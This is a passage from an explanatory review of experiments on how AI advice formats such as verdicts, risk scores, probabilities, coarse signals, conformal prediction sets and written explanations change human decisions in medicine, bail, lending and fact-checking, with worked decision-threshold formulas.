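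Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with the control group, it was lower by 0.19 with the verdict alone, by 0.34 with the verdict and explanation, and by 0.21 with the verdict and exploration tool. In the group without a verdict it was lower by only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. The groups with the verdict alone and with the verdict and explanation also became more lenient between the first ten trials and the last ten. The verdict alone was the fastest display, at 28.9 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 seconds for people who explored the evidence without a verdict.

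It isn't clear that the shift made people's judgement worse, although Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". In their statistical model, the baseline criterion is 1.16, which is very strict, so even the most lenient group still required a lot of evidence. For someone with a *d′* of 1 (an assumed value), lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 9%. That is an improvement if themes are present half the time and both mistakes are equally bad, but it might not be one in a criminal investigation.

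They also conclude that expertise does not protect people from a verdict's influence, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but about the same criterion. This is weak evidence, since the participants were laypeople and a similar average criterion does not show that a verdict shifts the criterion by the same amount in people who know more.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

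The lack of a difference in accuracy rules out a very large advantage for any of the five displays in this task, but not a moderate one. Each group had about 58 people making 20 judgements each, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 4 percentage points, or more if some people are consistently better than others. The experiment would probably not have detected an improvement of three correct decisions in every hundred, which would be well worth having in a hospital.

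Displays that perform equally well with an AI that is right 70% of the time may differ from each other with a more or less accurate AI, as the invented forms A and B did above and below 75%. Benk and Miller don't report *R* and *W*, so we can't estimate how the displays would compare with another AI.

### Why a recommendation contains a value judgement

In the dermatology trial, knowing what a condition might be did little to help people decide what to do. Participants also chose a next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment. About 60% of the web-search group chose correctly, compared with about 63% of those who saw the dermatologists' list, and the AI's list made no significant difference. In 30% of evaluations, people with the AI's list chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have, compared with 27% for web search. Sayres and Liu (2026) explain in *Research into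 how AI can help users understand skin conditions* that they deliberately left the next step to the user to avoid being prescriptive.

The obvious remedy is to have the AI recommend an action. But a recommendation requires a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as an estimate of how likely the condition is. Let *q* be the probability that action is needed. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when it is needed and *C* the cost of acting needlessly, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains *B* with probability *q* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile on average when

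*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Adding *qC* to both sides gives *q*(*C* + *B*) > *C*, and therefore the rule is to act when

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing this kind of threshold to medicine in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy.

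Two people might have the same shoulder injury and the same 30% chance of needing an operation. The operation would benefit either of them by 6 units if needed. A needless operation would do 2 units of harm to an office worker, mostly discomfort, and 6 units to a self-employed roofer, who would lose months of income.

| | *C* | *B* | Threshold | Average gain from operating at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
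| Office worker | 2 | 6 | 2/8 = 25% | 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = +0.4 |
| Roofer | 6 | 6 | 6/12 = 50% | 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 6 = −2.4 |

The office worker should have the operation and the roofer shouldn't. An AI that recommends operating whenever the risk is above 25% gives the roofer bad advice even though its estimate of 30% is right, so a more accurate model wouldn't help. A yes-or-no verdict can cause the same problem if people act on it directly. An AI that reports "needs surgery" whenever that is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, which suits the roofer but is too high for the office worker.

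### Recommendations to judges in Kentucky

Recommendations can also change decisions without telling people anything new. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Court officers used a checklist based on past cases to score each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being rearrested. They could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law did not change how the scores were calculated.

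The law set the threshold at 14 points, which covered 90% of defendants. Judges had previously released only 32% without money bail, so matching their practice would have meant a threshold of about 4 points. The predictions would have been the same with either threshold, so the choice reflected how lenient the legislature wanted judges to be.

After the change, release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise may be because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates they had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases close to the threshold.

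Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if the defendant then commits a crime. In the formula, with money bail as the action, *B* includes the blame a judge avoids by requiring bail. If *C* is 1 and *B* is 4, the threshold is 20%. If a recommendation to release reduces *B* to 2, the threshold rises to 33%, and a defendant with a 30% risk no longer has to pay. Consistent with this explanation, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards.

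Blame may not be the only explanation, though. The Kentucky recommendation was backed by law, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason, if only a few words. Advice from a commercial product might have less influence.

### An instruction or a flag

If recommendations are so influential, a designer might soften their wording. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 test of this idea with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. They had to send medical help, or the police if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. They also trained one version of GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest the police more often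 for African-American and Muslim men.

Some participants saw an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Without AI advice, neither race nor religion made a clear difference to their decisions. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, which would raise a 40% chance of a call to 51%. With biased flags, the ratio was 1.12, which is compatible with no difference. The confidence intervals of the two ratios overlap a lot, so on their own they are not strong evidence that biased instructions affect decisions more than biased flags do.

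The difference is much clearer in how closely people followed the AI. The table shows the odds of calling the police when the AI favoured it, divided by the odds when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the AI had no influence.

| | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased AI, clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Unbiased AI, non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Biased AI, clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Biased AI, non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 |

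Flags made people ignore the biased AI, but they also weakened the influence of the unbiased one, and non-experts barely responded to it. The two displays differed in how much advice they gave as well as in their wording, because the flag groups saw no flag when the model's output was medical help.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Depending on their group, they saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five experts had rated every treatment beforehand.

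| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The most direct advice did best, but its lead was statistically significant only over advice on which options to avoid. Its 9-point advantage over no advice could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). Similarly, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that in trauma care, AI-provided information detectably improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

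Physicians did surprisingly well with recommendations that were usually not the best choice. They overrelied on them to some extent. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. But when the advice was poor, they often seem to have picked a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the AI's suggestion on fluids and changing the drugs. These neighbouring choices were top-rated far more often than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians reconsidered the case when they disagreed with a single recommendation, while several options took more effort to interpret.

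This may explain part of the conflict with the hotline experiment. A physician with 16 treatments to consider can accept part of the advice, but someone choosing between the police and medical help has to accept or reject all of it. An instruction may therefore be riskier when only two actions are possible.

### Risk scores without a recommendation

A designer could also show the risk without a recommendation and let people apply their own values. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that showing the risk can change those values. They asked 2,140 online workers to consider either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Half saw a risk score, in steps of 10%, with no recommendation.

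To separate people's beliefs about risk from their willingness to accept it, Green and Chen had some participants estimate risks and others make decisions. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. (Asking the same people for both would have drawn their attention to risk.)

In the loan experiment, the scores made estimates more accurate and lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without scores and 23.1% with them, though it should have fallen sharply if people had been equally willing to lend at a given risk. In terms of the formula, people with scores were acting on a lower threshold. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7% without scores and 18.8% with them.

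In the bail experiment, the scores made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and rose by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Green and Chen estimate that this widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants didn't seem to notice the change, and those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

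Another possible explanation for the loan result is that people who have to enter a percentage copy the AI's score more readily than people who have to approve or reject a loan. If so, the decision-makers perceived more risk than the estimates suggest, and their threshold may have changed less.

Later field studies suggest that scores have a smaller influence on professionals. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county where child protection teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 in their morning meetings but, for technical reasons, not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations, the score slightly reduced the share of low-risk reports that teams took further but had no such effect on higher-risk reports. Its influence faded over time. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human)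 Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range.

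## Giving a probability, a coarse signal or a set of possible answers

A designer who shows people a risk score also has to decide how precisely to report it. The screen could show the exact figure, one of three levels, or only whether the figure is above 50%. If a question has many possible answers, the screen could list those the AI can't rule out. Coarser signals contain less information, but people who misuse precise information may make better decisions with them.

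### Predicting which display works best

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) develops a way to compare displays without testing every one. It considers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and an AI that gives a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* decides correctly. It reflects however people respond to *x*, including by ignoring it or checking less carefully.

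The shape of *V* shows whether hiding information can help. In the team's fact-checking experiment, people judged about 73% of statements correctly when they saw a probability of 24%, and 79% when they saw 81%. Suppose half the statements have the first probability and half the second. If people saw the exact probabilities, they would judge 76% correctly on average. If the AI instead reported the average probability, 52.5%, for every statement, accuracy would be *V*(0.525), or roughly 63%.

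Merging lowers accuracy here because *V* is convex, meaning the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Showing separate figures gives an accuracy on that line, while showing a merged figure gives an accuracy on the curve below it. If *V* is convex everywhere, merging cases never improves accuracy, so full disclosure is the best display.

*V* could have another shape if people work less when the AI seems surer. In an invented example, people who see 50% check carefully and are right 75% of the time, while people who see 30% or 70% just follow the AI and are right 70% of the time. Reporting 50% for an equal mix of the 30% and 70% cases would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points.

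*V* also shows when the AI should decide alone. An AI that answers yes when *x* is above one half and no when it is below will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). It should decide alone wherever this probability is higher than *V*(*x*).

| Probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the probability | Better decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
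| 50% | 50% | 62% | person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI should decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%. People who used the probability as well as possible would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. So wherever *V* is below the AI's accuracy, people are using the advice too little.

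The team predicts the results of untested displays by assuming that only the reported probability matters. A reported 57% should then have the same effect however it is worded, and whether the AI gave 57% to every case in the group or 45% to half and 69% to the rest. This assumption can't be exactly true, so the team tested the predictions in a second experiment.

### Five ways to divide the work

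In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned the right answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the team had calibrated its probabilities. The team used the first-stage results to estimate *V*. In the second stage, new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

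| Policy | Expected from first stage | Measured in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
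| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Under the policies without AI probabilities, people knew only what share of the statements they would see was true. The predictions came within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI help, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for them.

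If people have to make every decision, they should see the probability, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Rounding it to one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact figure. Participants saw these levels as numbers (24%, 57% and 81%), so the experiment doesn't show that a coloured light or a phrase would work equally well. With either display, people were still less accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 73.3%.

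Selective automation beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. That matches the gain Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking and is well above the 0.4 points Xu and colleagues found across more varied tasks. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. *V* is fairly flat between 33% and 69%, so it makes little difference whether a person learns that the AI's probability is 45% or 60%.

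Selective automation also saved people a lot of time. When they saw the probability and decided only the statements the AI had not decided, they spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting those decided by the AI as taking no time. They spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided all of them with the same information. An organisation might choose selective automation for the time saved alone.

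### Why people made too little use of the AI

Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the AI's probability with the person's own final estimate. The model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people themselves across both stages. At least 7.7% of people's errors therefore came from combining the information badly.

To tell whether people distrusted the AI or trusted themselves too much, the team estimated how much weight people gave each source. In a simple version of the team's model, people raise the odds from the AI to the power 0.8 and the odds from their own research to the power 1.6, then multiply the results. Both powers should be 1 if the two sources are independent and if true and false statements are equally common.

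Suppose the AI gives a statement 3-to-1 odds of being true, and a person's own search suggests odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying 3 by ½ gives odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance that the statement is true. With the weights people used, the odds are 3^0.8 × (½)^1.6, or about 0.8, which is a 44% chance. The person calls the statement false, mainly because they gave their own search too much weight.

Their estimates were overconfident in general: 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way.

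An earlier study of radiologists found powers of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own judgement. In the example above, those powers give a 42% chance, so a radiologist would make the same mistake by distrusting the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but discount outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. If so, a record of the AI's accuracy might help the radiologist, while the amateur would need to see how often their own confident answers turn out to be wrong.

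Showing the probability also reduced the time people spent searching and reading by roughly a tenth. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave 50%. The accuracy of people's own information hardly changed overall, though it fell by 2.7 points on statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. Effort could matter more in other settings. The team cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40% and people did better with a less precise AI.

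### The same people with a stronger AI

Because *V* describes people rather than the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen with a better model without another experiment. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, web access and 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
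| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under this last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Leaving the uncertain statements to people gains about 2.3 points over the AI alone with GPT-4o, but only about 0.4 with Sol. People would still decide one in seven of Sol's statements, but in most of these Sol's probability is close to 33% or 69%, and there people are barely more accurate than the AI. If people had to decide every statement, they would lose more than 3 points.

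Even the small gain may be an overestimate. The estimate depends on people being as accurate on the statements Sol was uncertain about as they were on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. But Sol could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so if Sol is still uncertain after reading the obvious pages, a person's search is less likely to settle the matter. The team also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the ground-truth label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

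### When a two-way signal beats the probability

An experiment with loan specialists produced the opposite result on full disclosure. For *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. They decided on real loan applications from the lender Home Credit, whose repayment records showed whether each decision was correct. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct one.

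| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The two-way signal at 50% beat the exact probability by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The lead shrank to about 3 points, still statistically significant, when the analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the two-way signal at 50%. With the other two thresholds, they did no better than with the application alone, so reducing the information wasn't enough by itself to help.

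A less informative signal can improve a decision. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, but the specialist has a poor impression of the application. If that impression adds no information to the AI's estimate, the specialist should approve the loan. But a specialist who gives the impression too much weight may refuse it. If the screen shows only that the probability is above 50%, the specialist is more likely to approve, because the probability could be anything up to 100%. The signal groups cases where specialists tend to go wrong with stronger cases where they would have followed the AI anyway.

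A badly placed threshold can push the specialist towards the wrong decision. With a threshold of 70%, for example, the applicant with a 60% chance gets a "no". Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best threshold is usually close to the point where someone who knew only the AI's probability would switch from refusing to approving. That point was 50% in their experiment because both mistakes cost the same. A bank that loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan would need a higher threshold, which it could calculate with the *C*/(*C* + *B*) rule.

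A signal at this threshold is in effect a verdict. The main difference between the two experiments is whether people had information the AI lacked. The loan AI had everything in the application and more, and specialists' own impressions did not improve predictions of repayment once the AI's probability was taken into account. Overriding the AI could therefore only lower accuracy on average, and the best display was the one that led people to follow it most. In the fact-checking experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so they benefited from knowing when its answers were uncertain.

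Agarwal and colleagues' data fit this account. They calculate that a two-way signal would be best in fact-checking too if the aim were to make people follow the AI rather than decide correctly.

The loan specialists would have done even better by leaving the decisions to the AI, which was right 82% of the time on its own. But Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that legal liability and fair-lending rules often keep a person in charge. When a person must decide, a designer should first check whether that person's judgement helps predict the outcome once the AI's probability is known. If it doesn't, a verdict is probably better than a percentage.

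The answer may differ even within one profession. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. Questioning an AI helps only if people can spot some of its errors, so those officers probably had useful knowledge that the specialists in the other experiment, who saw only a short form, lacked.

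People don't always want the display that suits them. When offered a choice, 69 of the 149 specialists asked for the probability, 45 for a two-way signal and 35 for no AI at all. Many of them would have set the threshold above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points. They have registered a follow-up, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), to test signals adapted to each person.

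### Confidence in numbers and in words

Chatbots seldom show a probability, so people judge a chatbot's confidence from its text, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.

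People generally thought the models' answers were more accurate than they were. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers calls this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". The choice of questions may explain part of it. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may have expected them to do as well as they usually do.

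That can't explain why people were also poor at telling which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's ratings were higher for the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

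The team then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the phrase. It also rose when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A designer who adds detail to an answer may therefore raise people's trust in it without giving them a reason to.

In this experiment the phrases did not depend on the model's actual confidence. To see what would happen if they did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In those judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect might be larger in practice, because people could learn over time that the phrases reflect the model's confidence.

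But matching the phrases did not make people's own answers more accurate. Participants answered the exam questions after seeing the model's answer, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they knew too little about the subject to do better than the model, and were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answer.

This limits what any statement of confidence can achieve on its own. If an AI's best answer to a question with four options has a 40% probability, each of the other three has a lower one. A person who sees the 40% has no reason to switch answers unless they know something about the question or can look it up. Low confidence is useful as a prompt to check, which the fact-checkers with web access could do.

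People can combine a numerical probability with other odds or compare it with a threshold, while a phrase like "somewhat sure" may mean 60% to one reader and 80% to another. Steyvers and colleagues tested only phrases, so their results don't show whether phrases or numbers work better. The stoplight result suggests three levels can be enough, at least when each comes with a number.

However, the reliability of a probability depends on how it is obtained. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability that a statement was true from GPT-4o's next-word probabilities, the model's verdicts were right 73.3% of the time. When they asked the model for a probability instead, accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely more than the 66% from calling every statement true. A designer should therefore check a chatbot's stated confidence, such as "I'm 80% sure", against known answers before showing it to anyone.

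### How to build a prediction set

When a question has more than two possible answers, an AI can express uncertainty by giving several. The top-two display that Xu and colleagues tested always listed two answers, regardless of the AI's confidence. A prediction set instead varies in length, with one answer when the AI is confident and more when it isn't. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which sets the length so that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases.

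Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. For example, the designer of an AI that identifies birds in photographs might want it to give sets of possible species that contain the right one 80% of the time.

1. Collect photographs that the AI wasn't trained on and whose species is known. Here there are nine.
2. Note the probability the AI gives to the correct species in each. Suppose these are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
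3. Subtract each from 100% to get an error score. The scores run from 5% for the first photograph to 90% for the last.
4. Multiply the number of photographs plus one by the target, 10 × 0.8 = 8, rounding up if necessary. The eighth-lowest error score, 70%, is the cut-off.
5. For a new photograph, list every species with an error score of 70% or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

If the AI gives the bird in a new photograph an 85% chance of being a sparrow and a 10% chance of being a finch, the set contains only sparrow. If it gives 42% to sparrow, 35% to finch and 23% to wren, the set contains sparrow and finch.

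The method works even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new photograph comes from the same mix as the other nine, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. In eight of those ten positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the correct species.

That 80% is an average over many possible groups of nine calibration photographs. An unlucky group could produce sets that contain the right answer much less often. With nine photographs, the true rate typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points (one standard deviation), compared with 1.3 points for 999. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore warns that the guarantee is useful in practice only with enough calibration cases.

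The 80% rate is also an average over the new cases, so sets for common birds could be right 90% of the time and sets for rare ones 40%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for eye disease, found that conformal prediction brought the overall rate close to its target even for poorly calibrated models, but cautioned that this doesn't make the predictions reliable for an individual patient.

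### Whether prediction sets help

Cresswell and colleagues tested sets of possible answers on 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs flashed for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets. The top-three lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often. Everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

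People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers on all three tasks, and more accurate than people working alone. On the comments, for example, they scored 59.1%, against 55.4% for people shown three answers. The sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length showed people which cases were hard.

The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A set with one answer is a verdict that appears only when the AI is confident, so much of the benefit may come from giving verdicts selectively. The experiment lacked the natural comparison, a group that always saw one answer. On the comments, the AI's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people who copied it would have beaten people with sets by 8 points. The AI alone also classified names better than people with sets did. People with sets beat the AI only on the photographs, where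 even unaided people beat it. This fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across many experiments.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 participants labelled photographs with no AI help or with the AI's single top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The sets did no better than the other AI displays on ordinary photographs, and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage on photographs distorted with added effects such as blur or snow, especially when the sets were short. The distortion made the AI's top answers much less accurate, while the sets grew longer and still usually contained the right label.

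A difference in design helps reconcile the two experiments. The lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came with the AI's probability for each answer, while Cresswell and colleagues left the probabilities out. If people can already see how sure the AI is, a set's length tells them little more. Sets in the image-labelling task could also become unmanageably long. In a pool of 25,000 undistorted images, more than 1,000 had sets with over 100 labels.

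Short sets are easier to use. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less refined method, the average set for the comments grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) also found that people choose more accurately from smaller sets, unless the images are very easy. A designer can shorten the sets by lowering the target, but then more of them will leave out the right answer. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that, with a well-calibrated model, people may do better if they have to choose from the set than if they can pick any answer.

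Trying to make sets fair can backfire for the same reason. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that sets mostly improved people's accuracy but could improve it more for some groups of cases than for others. Making sets contain the right answer equally often for every group widened these gaps, probably because the groups that are harder for the AI then get longer sets, which are less helpful.

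In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a more basic problem is that the guarantee has no clear connection to the decision a person is trying to make. A set containing eczema and melanoma looks the same whether the chance of melanoma is 10% or 45%, a difference that could decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile.

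## Adding an explanation to the verdict

A stated probability warns people that the AI may be wrong about a case, but reasons might also show them where the mistake is. If an AI advises against a loan because the applicant has no job, and the application form lists one, the loan officer knows to look again. This hope drove much of the work on explaining AI outputs. As *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes it, an explanation that doesn't fit the verdict should make people sceptical, so they would learn case by case when to follow the AI and when to question it.

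### The first experiments

Early results were disappointing. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on law school admission questions and reviews of books and beer. Some participants saw the AI's confidence, while others saw reasons for its top answer or its top two. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can help convince people of a wrong answer.

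Their own meta-analysis started from 393 articles and kept the nine that reported enough data. In 11 comparisons between AI advice with and without an explanation, the average difference was 0.07 on the same scale as Hedges' *g*, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Explained advice beat no advice by 0.59. An experiment that compares explained advice only with no advice can therefore make explanations look useful when most of the benefit came from the verdict.

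This is better evidence than the null result of Vaccaro and colleagues because each experiment tested both displays on the same task, whereas they compared experiments that differed in many other ways. But the 11 comparisons included only 999 observations, and the team counted stated confidence as a kind of explanation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The effects also varied a lot. The team calculated that the true effect in another experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

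An average effect near zero could also result from a benefit when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, so researchers have to report the two cases separately.

### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested how well 623 people without medical training could tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without the AI's help. The team chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly ten of them. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's output and half saw it first, and this order affected how readily they deferred to it.

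Each participant saw one of four displays. The first showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The second added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and the third added similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth added a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to people's unaided accuracy.

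| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays come in the same order in every column. The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong, as expected if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more. Written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong but still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI made few errors. The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from written explanations compared with the plain prediction was barely significant (*p* = 0.035).

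Across all displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but people would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time.

Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanoma, accuracy on melanoma can only have risen by about 1 point. The overall improvement is therefore less impressive than it looks, because missing a melanoma is much worse than having a harmless mole examined.

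### How accurate the AI must be

These figures are enough to work out when a written explanation is worth adding to the prediction. When the AI was right, the explanation added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points to what the plain prediction achieved. When the AI was wrong, it cost another 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. In the team-accuracy formula, the explanation raised *R* by 4.8 points and lowered *W* by 6.5. Call the extra gain *g* and the extra loss *h*. The explanation improves accuracy overall when

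*pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*

which is the same as

*p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*)

For the moles, this gives a break-even accuracy of 6.5/11.3, or about 57.5%. If the AI is right more often than that, laypeople should do better with the explanation, as long as they respond in the same way. The study's AI was right 83.3% of the time, and the explanation raised their accuracy by about 2.9 points.

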